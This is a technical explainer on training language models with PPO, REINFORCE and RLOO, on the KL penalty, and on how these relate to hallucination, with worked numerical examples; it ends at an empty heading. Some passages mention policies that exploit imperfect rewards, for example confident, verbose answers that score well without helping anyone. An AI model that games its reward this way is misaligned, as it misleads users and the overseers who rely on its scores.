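# PPO, REINFORCE and RLOO for training language models, and the KL penalty's part in limiting hallucination

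## The training problem and its terms

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), REINFORCE and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) are reinforcement learning algorithms that developers use to adjust a language model after its initial training. In all three, the model writes answers, a scoring function gives each answer a number (the reward), and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring answers more probable. Most recipes also subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from an earlier version of itself, as measured by KL divergence. If the model makes fewer or more false statements after this training, the reward and the penalty are both possible causes.

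### Policies, completions and the training loop

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The prompt $x$ is the text that the model receives, and the completion $y$ is the whole text that it generates in answer. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write it, the probability of a completion of $T$ tokens is a product of next-token probabilities:

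$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make a completion with probability 0.36. In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation, and $\pi$ fits that description. So the policy is simply the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over completions given a prompt.

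Pretraining, the long first stage of next-token prediction on a huge corpus, does not by itself produce a model that answers questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example that such a model, asked for the capital of France, might go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes this by imitation. Developers collect prompts with good example answers and minimise the average of $-\ln \pi(y\mid x)$ over them, which raises the probability of each example answer token by token. But SFT can only make the given answers more likely, and its loss has no term that marks an answer as bad. According to Lambert, the reinforcement learning stage that usually follows works on whole responses and shows the model what to avoid as well as what to prefer.

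In each round of that stage, the training program draws a batch of prompts from a dataset, the policy samples one or more completions for each prompt, and the scoring function gives each completion a reward $r(x,y)$. The program then updates the policy's parameters to make completions with higher rewards more probable, and the updated policy generates the completions for the next batch. PPO, REINFORCE and RLOO differ in how they compute the update from the rewards.

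The standard language-model setup is a simplified form of reinforcement learning. The whole completion counts as a single action with a single reward, and it has no influence on the next prompt. By contrast, a thermostat that learns by trial and error changes the room's temperature, and so the situation it faces next. The single reward is awkward for hallucination because, when a two-hundred-word answer contains one invented date, the reward does not identify the faulty sentence.

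### Where the reward comes from

Rewards have two main sources. One is a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to give a completion one score. Comparisons are there for a practical reason: in early experiments Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people had trouble giving consistent absolute scores, so they had labelers pick the best of four candidates. Two candidates are now the textbook case. Let $y_c$ be the completion that the labeler chose and $y_r$ the one that the labeler rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of pairwise contests, turns the gap between their scores into a probability of preference:

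$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training the reward model means minimising the logistic loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs. If the chosen completion scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the predicted probability of the human choice is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. With the two scores the wrong way round, the loss is 1.313. Only the difference counts. Adding 100 to every score leaves the loss untouched, so no particular value of the reward means "true", or even "good".

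The reward model learns whatever made labelers choose one text over another. False statements lower the reward if labelers checked the facts, but a confident tone raises it if that swayed them. As an example of this failure, Lambert describes verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without helping anyone.

The other source is a task reward, a score computed by a check rather than learned from preferences. Early versions used BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, which both count the word sequences that the machine's text shares with a human-written one. More recent task rewards test whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer, or whether a program passes its tests. For factual text, the check may be an entailment classifier, a model that judges whether one passage follows from another. A task reward is harder to exploit than a reward model,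 but it measures only what its check covers, so a check that compares final answers does not detect false statements in the steps leading to them.

### KL divergence and the penalty

Either kind of reward is an imperfect stand-in for what the designers want, and an optimiser will exploit the differences. Ziegler and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the reward in one experiment and argued that optimising it without a constraint would lead to incoherent text. They therefore penalised the policy for departing from a frozen model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and this approach became standard. The reference policy is usually the model from which reinforcement learning starts, most often the SFT model.

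The measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Take a prompt with only two possible completions. The reference policy writes the first with probability 0.8 and the second with 0.2, while the policy, after some training, writes each half of the time. Then

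$$\mathrm{KL}=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2}=-0.235+0.458=0.223$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The value of the KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so it is not strictly a distance, though people call it one. Swapping the arguments in the example gives 0.193, which is a small change, but the difference can be much larger. Suppose the reference policy gives the second completion a probability of only 0.001 and the policy raises it to 0.5. The penalty is 2.76 nats. If the reference policy instead writes both completions equally often and the policy cuts the second to 0.001, the penalty is only 0.69 nats. The policy is therefore penalized heavily for taking up a completion that the reference policy almost never writes, and much less for dropping one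 that it writes often. This smaller penalty applies even if the dropped completion is the correct one, so a harmful change can incur little penalty.

Writers disagree on what to call the two directions of the KL divergence. Lambert calls $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the reverse KL, while Zeng and colleagues call it the forward KL, so it is safer to write out the order of the arguments. SFT, by comparison, amounts to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{expert}}\,\|\,\pi)$, where the policy is the second argument and the samples come from the people who wrote the example answers.

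The KL divergence in the penalty cannot be computed exactly because there are too many possible completions to sum over. But it is an average under the policy's own probabilities, so the training program can estimate it from the completions it has already sampled from the policy for scoring. For each completion, the program subtracts the log-probability under the reference policy from the log-probability under the policy. In the example, the first completion yields −0.470 and the second +0.916, and the average over many samples approaches 0.223. A single sample can give a negative value even though the divergence cannot be negative. The estimate covers only the prompts in the training set, so it does not measure how far the policy has moved on other prompts.

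With a coefficient $\beta$ to set the strength of the penalty, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

Since the divergence is itself an average over the policy's samples, the penalty can move inside the reward. Ziegler and colleagues wrote the result as a modified reward for each completion, now often called the shaped reward:

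$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose the second completion earns a reward of 1 and the first earns 0, with $\beta=0.1$. The shaped rewards are then 0.908 for the second and 0.047 for the first, which collects a small bonus because the policy now writes it less often than the reference policy does. Their average under the policy is 0.478, exactly the mean reward of 0.5 minus 0.1 times 0.223. Changing $\beta$ changes which policy comes out ahead:

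| Probabilities of the two completions | Mean reward | KL from reference (nats) | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 (the reference policy) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.478 | 0.277 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.0 | 1.609 | 0.839 | −0.609 |

With the weak KL penalty, the policy that always produces the rewarded completion is the best of these three. With the strong penalty, that policy is worse than the untrained one, and the halfway policy is best. The exact optimum has a closed form, which weights the reference policy's probabilities by the reward.

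### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed a few times. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the word from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, to summarisation. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if any span of it lacks support in the input document. It divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misuse material from the document, and extrinsic ones, which add material that the document does not contain.

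*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives what became the standard examples of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. In the first, the source text reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary gives the year as 2021. This is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the source. Another summary adds that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. This is an extrinsic hallucination because the source neither supports nor contradicts it, though it may well be true.

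A chatbot often has no source document, so the old definition has to be extended. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, keeps intrinsic hallucination for conflict with the input and redefines extrinsic hallucination as text inconsistent with the model's training data. It also separates hallucination from factual error, so an answer that has gone out of date does not count as a hallucination. An answer can also be factually correct but unfaithful to its source. This happens if a document gives the wrong year for a vaccine's approval, 2018, and a model asked what the document reports gives the correct year, 2019. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects to the rival division into "faithfulness" and "factuality" errors because it lets such answers pass as faithful.

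For training experiments, a hallucination can be defined broadly as a statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported. It is intrinsic if it conflicts with the given text, and extrinsic if it conflicts with outside knowledge or has no support there. Because the definition is so broad, two experiments can both report "less hallucination" but have measured different things. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks. It evaluates on both RAGTruth, a set of answers with word-level human annotations against supplied documents, and three HalluLens tasks for extrinsic hallucination. Rewards need the same care, because one that checks a summary against its article will penalize true additions as well as false ones.

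### Topic drift and policy drift

"Drift" is also ambiguous. Topic drift occurs when a completion moves away from what the prompt asked about, even if every sentence in it is true. Policy drift is an increase in the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, whatever happens to the text.

Asked "When did the FDA approve the first Ebola vaccine?", a reference policy might nearly always answer in a full sentence and give the bare reply "2019" with probability 0.01. If training for brevity raises that probability to 0.99, and the full sentence is the only alternative, the KL divergence from the reference is about 4.5 nats. That is a large policy drift, but every answer is still on topic. If instead half of the reference policy's completions digress into the general history of vaccination, and the trained policy is an exact copy of it, the divergence is zero even though half of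 the answers are off topic.

The KL penalty is connected to hallucination when the reference policy stays on topic. In one set of experiments, Ziegler and colleagues had models continue passages from books by 24 tokens and asked labelers to judge only the style of the result. They chose to "rely on the KL term to encourage coherence and topicality". They also used the term to keep the output varied and to keep the policy within the range of texts where the reward model's scores are valid.

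Truth was not on their list, and KL divergence does not measure it. In the earlier example, the reference policy gave two completions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If those completions are answers to the Ebola question, the first "2021" and the second "2019", moving to even odds cuts the share of false answers from 80% to 50%, with a divergence of 0.223 nats. If the answers are swapped, the same move raises the share of false answers from 20% to 50%. The divergence is still 0.223 nats because the formula uses only the two sets of probabilities. This leaves open how the KL term could affect hallucination.

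## From REINFORCE to PPO, 1992–2017

Training needs a rule that turns rewards into changes to the policy's parameters. The usual method, differentiating the reward with respect to the parameters, does not work directly because the parameters affect the reward only through randomly sampled tokens, and a random draw has no derivative. REINFORCE, introduced in 1992, avoids this problem. PPO followed in 2017, with a critic and a limit on the size of each update.

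### REINFORCE

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, studied small networks whose units give random outputs, but his derivation fits a language model just as well. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters. For one prompt, the average reward is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

The gradient $\nabla J$ collects the derivatives of $J$ with respect to all the parameters, and a small step along it raises the average reward. The reward of a given completion does not depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities need differentiating:

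$$\nabla J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

This sum has far too many terms to compute. Nor can the program estimate it from the policy's own samples as it stands, because it is not an average under the policy's probabilities. The log-derivative identity turns it into one. The derivative of $\ln f$ is $f'/f$, so $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$, and therefore

$$\nabla J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

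A single sampled completion now gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient: its reward times the gradient of its log-probability. The reward itself needs no derivative, so a human rating or a passed test will do. And since the probability of a completion is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and the estimate becomes

$$\hat g=r(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

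The factor $\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is also the gradient that SFT uses, but in SFT a person writes the completion. REINFORCE is therefore SFT on the model's own completions, each weighted by its reward. A completion with a negative weight becomes less probable.

The gradient estimate can be checked by hand for the earlier policy, which writes the first of two completions with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. A single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of the second, $\sigma(\theta)=0.2$. The derivative of the log-probability is then 0.8 for the second completion and −0.2 for the first. If the second earns a reward of 1 and the first earns 0, the gradient estimate is 0.8 when the policy writes the second and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is the true gradient.

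Because the update sums over tokens, every token in an answer gets the same share of the credit or blame, so an invented date in a good answer becomes more probable along with everything else. Training corrects the error only on average, if answers with the invented date score lower than answers without it and the program samples enough of both. Williams called REINFORCE "generally very slow even when it succeeds". He found the episodic version, where one reward arrives at the end of an episode, especially slow because it spreads credit equally over every step.

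### Baselines

Most of the noise in the estimate can come from an arbitrary constant added to every reward. Scores of 11 and 10 from a reward model represent the same preference as 1 and 0, but REINFORCE multiplies by the reward itself. With scores of 11 and 10, drawing the second completion gives an estimate of 8.8, and drawing the first gives −2. The average is still 0.16, but the standard deviation rises from 0.32 to 4.32, and four draws out of five now push the policy towards the worse completion.

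The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\pi_\theta\,\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta}{\pi_\theta}=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

The probabilities of all completions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof can move $b$ outside the sum over completions only if $b$ does not depend on the sampled completion. The baseline may depend on the prompt, and RLOO would later compute it from other completions for the same prompt. In the token-by-token form, the baseline for token $t$ may also depend on all earlier tokens.

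The KL penalty makes the shaped reward depend on $\theta$ through $\ln\pi_\theta$, so differentiating the reward adds the term $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\ln\pi_\theta]$ to the gradient. This term is zero by the same identity, so the training program can treat the shaped reward as a fixed number.

In the example with scores of 11 and 10, the choice of baseline has these effects:

| Baseline | Estimate from the first completion (drawn 80% of the time) | Estimate from the second (20%) | Average | Standard deviation |
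|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | 8.80 | 0.16 | 4.32 |
| 10.2, the mean reward | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 10.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

Removing the part of the reward that all completions share helps because that part adds noise without indicating which completion is better. It multiplies a random quantity, and only a very large sample would average out the resulting noise.

The mean reward is the natural baseline but not quite the best one, as the last row shows. Williams reported that the variance-minimising baseline was harder to estimate and had given only a slight gain in early simulations. Using a sensible baseline rather than none made a much bigger difference. He pointed out that if all rewards are positive and the baseline is zero, a unit with two possible outputs performs a biased random walk and can settle permanently on the worse one. Any baseline between the two rewards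 makes every update go in the right direction.

### Early text generation

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues at Facebook AI Research tried REINFORCE on text in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). They trained recurrent networks, the usual text generators of the time, to write news headlines, translate German subtitles into English and caption images. The reward was ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, for the headlines and BLEU for the other two tasks. They could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time, so they reported no scores for it.

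They blamed the untrained starting network and the number of choices. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{40}$ possible sentences of ten words, and an untrained network picks words more or less at random. Nearly everything it writes is gibberish with about the same low score, so REINFORCE gets very little information about which choices to make more likely.

MIXER first trained the network to imitate human-written text. This cut its perplexity, roughly the number of words it was choosing between at each step, from about 10,000 to about 50. MIXER then kept the imitation loss for most of each sentence and applied REINFORCE only to the last two or three words. In later stages, it moved the boundary back a few words at a time until REINFORCE covered the whole sentence. Training also failed to make progress when the two losses were mixed without this gradual schedule.

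MIXER scored higher than imitation alone on headlines (16.22 against 13.01), translation (20.73 against 17.74) and captioning (29.16 against 27.8). But the improvement was specific to the measure used as the reward. ROUGE and BLEU both measure word overlap, yet headline models trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of the model trained only by imitation, while those trained on BLEU scored 9.32.

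Neither measure tests whether a sentence is true. In one of the paper's sample outputs, the source sentence reports the Greek prime minister's warning that Greece risks bankruptcy if it does not take radical extra measures. MIXER's headline began "greece does not take radical measures", an intrinsic hallucination that presents the condition as a fact. This one example does not show that REINFORCE made hallucination worse, and the other models also did badly on it (one had Greece threatening measures). But the headline shares "does not take radical" with its source, and a reward that counts word pairs cannot penalize the missing "if".

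Ranzato and colleagues give high variance as the reason for their baseline, though variance was not their main complaint. They used a linear regression to predict the baseline from the network's internal state. The argument that variance made plain policy gradients impractical for hard problems came from simulated robotics, as did the techniques that language-model developers later adopted.

### The critic and generalised advantage estimation

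In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) argued that policy gradients had made limited progress on difficult control problems largely because they needed so many samples. The variance of the gradient estimate grows with the length of the episode, since the effect of each action is mixed with the effects of all the others. Suppose that each token in a 100-token completion independently adds or subtracts one point from the final reward. To estimate one token's contribution, the training algorithm has to separate it from the noise produced by the other 99, which has a standard deviation of almost 10 points.

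The actor-critic approach deals with this by training a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come from a partial completion. Write $s_t$ for the prompt together with the tokens before position $t$, and $V(s_t)$ for the critic's prediction. The program trains the critic by ordinary regression, minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that actually followed. Its prediction can then serve as the baseline for token $t$. The critic can also replace some of the noisy future reward, by way of the quantity

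$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that arrives at step $t$ (in the simplest text setting, zero until the last token) and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Lambert notes that language-model training sets $\gamma=1$, so it drops out. What remains is the change in the predicted outcome when the policy adds one more token, and if the critic is right, this is exactly the token's advantage.

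If the critic is wrong, $\delta_t$ is biased. The program could look further ahead before relying on a prediction, by adding up $\delta_t$ and $\delta_{t+1}$, or the next ten, at the cost of more noise. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) takes a weighted average over all these look-ahead lengths, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ for each extra step. The average simplifies to

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

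At $\lambda=0$, the estimate is just $\delta_t$. At $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the estimate is the actual reward minus $V(s_t)$, which is REINFORCE with the critic as its baseline. With $\gamma=1$, this version is unbiased however bad the critic is.

The Ebola question shows what is at stake. Suppose the policy answers "In 2021." and gets a reward of 0 because the year is wrong; a correct answer would have earned 1. The critic predicts 0.6 at the start and still 0.6 after "In". A good critic then drops to 0.1 after "2021", but a poor one stays at 0.6. With $\gamma=1$, the advantages are:

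| λ | Good critic: "In" | "2021" | full stop | Poor critic: "In" | "2021" | full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.28 | −0.55 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| 1 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.10 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

With a good critic and $\lambda=0$, nearly all of the blame goes to the false year. With a poor critic, the same setting assigns it all to the full stop instead, and more samples would not help as long as the critic keeps making this mistake. At $\lambda=1$, the year always gets a share of the blame, but so does the word "In", which is not an error. A critic can therefore help to locate a false statement only if it can detect one, which is difficult for a network trained on the same end-of-answer rewards.

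Schulman and colleagues considered bias the more dangerous problem, because a biased algorithm can settle on a poor solution even with unlimited data. Their best results generally came with $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99, fairly close to the unbiased end. The best range was 0.92 to 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart and 0.96 to 0.99 for a simulated two-legged walker. For getting a robot up off the floor, 0.96 did about as well as 1. These were all control problems with up to 2,000 time steps per episode, and the results do not show which value suits text.

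### Trust regions

Even with a good gradient estimate, the algorithm must choose how far to move along it. The gradient is valid only near the current parameters, and a bad step damages the policy that generates the next batch of data. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) limits the change in the policy's behaviour instead of the change in its parameters. The paper first proves that an update cannot lower the true objective if it maximises an approximate objective minus a sufficiently large multiple of the KL divergence between the old and new policies. The multiple is $4\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage. With $\epsilon=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it is 39,600, which allows only tiny steps. The practical algorithm therefore replaces the penalty with a fixed limit $\delta$ on the average $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$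 and takes the best step it can find within that limit. This makes the steps large enough to be useful, but the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO needs a fairly elaborate optimiser and does not work with some common network designs, including dropout and a shared network for policy and critic. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to get the same stability from ordinary gradient steps, and to take many steps on each batch of samples. REINFORCE takes one step and then discards the batch. Repeating the plain REINFORCE step on old data often led to destructively large updates.

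After the first step the policy is no longer the one that generated the batch. PPO keeps the probabilities from the generating policy, the old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and computes for each token the ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Maximising the average of $\rho_t\hat A_t$ gives more weight to tokens that the current policy favours more than the old one did. The gradient of $\rho_t$ is $\rho_t\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$, and at the start of an update every ratio is 1, so the first step is identical to REINFORCE with an advantage in place of the reward. But nothing in this objective stops the ratio from running far above 1 or down towards 0. PPO adds the clip:

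$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

The function $\mathrm{clip}$ replaces a ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$ and a ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$. (This $\epsilon$ is a setting that the developer picks, typically 0.2, and has nothing to do with the one in TRPO's bound.)

Take a token whose probability was 0.10 under the old policy and has risen to 0.15 after a few steps. The ratio is 1.5, and with $\epsilon=0.2$ the clipped ratio is 1.2. If the advantage is +1, the objective takes the smaller of 1.5 and 1.2. That is 1.2, a constant, so the gradient vanishes and this token no longer pushes its own probability up. If the advantage is −1, the choice is between −1.5 and −1.2. The smaller is −1.5, which still depends on the policy, so the gradient survives and pushes the probability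 back down. The table adds the mirror case, in which the probability has fallen to 0.05:

| New probability | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | Minimum | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | no gradient |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | pushes the probability down |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | pushes the probability up |
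| 0.05 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | no gradient |

A token with a negative advantage can become more probable because all tokens share the same parameters, so an update that raises one token's probability can unintentionally raise another's. The minimum in the formula keeps the gradient that corrects such changes, and removes it only when a token's probability has already moved far enough in the direction indicated by its advantage.

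Shared parameters are also why the clip is not a hard limit. A token with a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of +1 contributes no gradient, so nothing pulls its ratio back to 1.2, and updates from other tokens may raise it further. The clip range is also relative to the token's old probability. A token that starts at 0.001 reaches the upper limit at 0.0012, but one that starts at 0.9 never reaches it, because that would require a probability of 1.08.

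In each round of PPO, the current policy generates a batch and becomes the old policy. The program computes the advantages with GAE, then makes several passes over the batch in small pieces, taking a gradient step on each. The critic is trained at the same time to reduce its squared prediction error, and an optional bonus for entropy (randomness in the policy's choices) encourages exploration. The program then discards the batch and starts the next round.

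Schulman and colleagues compared ways of limiting the update on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. Without any limit the average was −0.39, worse than random, mostly because of a very low score on one task. Clipping averaged 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70 for $\epsilon$ of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. On 49 Atari games, PPO won 30 by average score over the whole of training, which favors fast learning, but only 19 by performance at the end, against 28 for an older method called ACER. The value of 0.2 comes from policies with two hidden layers of 64 units that controlled simulated joints, a setting rather far from language models.

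### The adaptive-KL variant

The same paper also contains a version of PPO with a KL penalty instead of the clip:

$$L^{\text{KLPEN}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\rho_t\hat A_t-\beta_{\text{old}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\Big]$$

The subscript on $\beta_{\text{old}}$ is added here to distinguish this coefficient from the $\beta$ in the shaped reward. The developer picks a target for the divergence per update. The program doubles the coefficient for the next update if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target, and halves it if the divergence is below the target divided by 1.5. With a target of 0.01 nats, the coefficient doubles after a divergence above 0.015, halves after one below about 0.0067, and otherwise stays the same. On the robot tasks, clipping scored 0.82, the best adaptive setting 0.74, and the best fixed coefficient 0.72. Clipping became the version people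 call PPO.

PPO's clipped and KL-penalty versions are closer than that comparison suggests. In *KLip-PPO*, Colletti and Holzinger (2026) proved that a KL penalty between successive policies gives exactly the same gradient as the clipped objective if its coefficient varies by sample with the probability ratio and the advantage. The coefficient jumps at the edge of the clipping range. The two losses produced indistinguishable training curves on five robot-control tasks.

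### The old policy and the reference policy

PPO contains a limit on policy change that is equivalent to a KL penalty, and the standard recipe for language models adds a separate KL penalty. The two are easy to confuse. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026), for instance, introduces PPO with an objective that subtracts $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})$ from the expected advantage. Apart from using the advantage instead of the reward, this looks just like the KL-penalised objective for language models, and only the subscript shows that it measures distance from a different policy.

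PPO's clip compares the policy with the old policy, which generated the current batch and which the program replaces every round. The clip is meant to make it safer to take several gradient steps on one batch. The KL penalty in the shaped reward compares the policy with the reference policy, which stays frozen for the whole run. Every PPO ratio returns to 1 at the start of each round, however far the policy has moved from the reference policy.

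Clipping is meant to limit how much the policy changes in each round, but small changes can add up to a large divergence from the reference policy. Suppose that the reference policy and the first old policy both give a certain single-token completion probability 0.001, and that this completion earns a high reward. Suppose also that clipping with $\epsilon=0.2$ works perfectly, so the probability rises by at most 20% per round. After 34 rounds it can reach 0.49. If we treat all other completions as one outcome, no single round moves the policy more than 0.014 nats from the old policy, but the total divergence from the reference policy is 2.7 nats. If the completion is a false answer, clipping slows its rise but doesn't prevent it.

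The KL penalty does not make individual updates safe. A policy close to the reference policy can still take one bad step on a stale batch, and the penalty lowers the reward only in the next round of completions, after the damage is done. A training program can use either the KL penalty or PPO's clipping without the other. The 2017 version of PPO had no reference policy and hardly needed one, because the robots it trained started from random behaviour that was not worth preserving.

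## PPO with a KL penalty becomes the standard recipe, 2017–2022

Unlike those robots, a pretrained language model starts with behaviour worth keeping. It writes grammatical sentences that mostly follow from the text before them, and no reward function describes that ability completely. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers combined PPO with a penalty from control theory that keeps the policy close to its starting point. OpenAI used the combination to train InstructGPT, which became the default model family in its commercial service.

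### KL control

KL control is a branch of stochastic optimal control, the study of how to steer systems that behave partly at random. The controller tries to earn reward while deviating as little as possible from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (2016), published at a conference in 2017, applied this to models that generate sequences. The prior policy $p$ was a model that had already learned to imitate a dataset, and the goal was a new policy $q$ that maximises

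$$L(q)=\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\big[r(\tau)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $\tau$ is a whole sequence. Multiplying by the positive constant $c$ does not change which policy is best, and it gives the expected reward minus $c$ times the divergence. This is the KL-penalised objective for language models, with $c$ in the place of $\beta$ and the prior policy in the place of the reference policy.

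The rewards came from music theory. A few rules cannot capture everything that makes a melody sound like music, so the prior policy had to supply the rest. Training used a form of Q-learning, which learns to predict the total future reward of each possible next token. Ziegler and colleagues adopted the same objective but optimised it with PPO, a policy gradient method.

### Language drift

Experiments with communicating agents showed why a constraint was necessary. In much of this research, the agents began with no language and invented whatever signals earned the most reward. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) proposed instead to teach the agents how to form sentences from image captions, so that the reward from a game would only have to teach them what to say. In the game, a speaker describes a picture and a listener has to identify it.

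Agents that already know a language can also lose it. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) demonstrated this with a translation game in which one agent translates a sentence into an intermediate language and another translates the result into a third. The agents earn a reward only for the final translation. Because the meaning should stay the same throughout, the researchers could check whether the intermediate sentence had kept it. After unconstrained policy-gradient training, the intermediate text had drifted from natural language. It was repetitive, and its distribution over tokens was too flat.

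To reduce the drift, the researchers added a language model's log-likelihood to the reward, so that natural-sounding sentences scored higher. This helped somewhat, but the sentences still did not keep the meaning of their source. A fluent translation with the wrong meaning is an intrinsic hallucination, which a fluency score cannot detect. The agents best preserved syntax and meaning, and also communicated best, when the researchers added a further loss that tied the sentences to images.

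The fluency reward had another side effect: the agents overused common grammatical words, and their token distribution became much sharper than that of natural language. The KL penalty guards against this, because it contains a term that the fluency reward lacks. Written out, the shaped reward is

$$r(x,y)+\beta\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\beta\ln\pi(y\mid x)$$

The middle term is a fluency reward, and the last one rewards the policy for keeping its output varied. Suppose the earlier reference policy writes two completions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and both get the same task reward. An exact copy of the reference policy has an average log-likelihood of −0.500, while a policy that always writes the first completion has −0.223, so the fluency reward alone favours dropping the second completion. Under the full KL penalty, the exact copy is best because its penalty is zero, while the policy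 that never varies has a penalty of $0.223\beta$.

### PPO with human preferences

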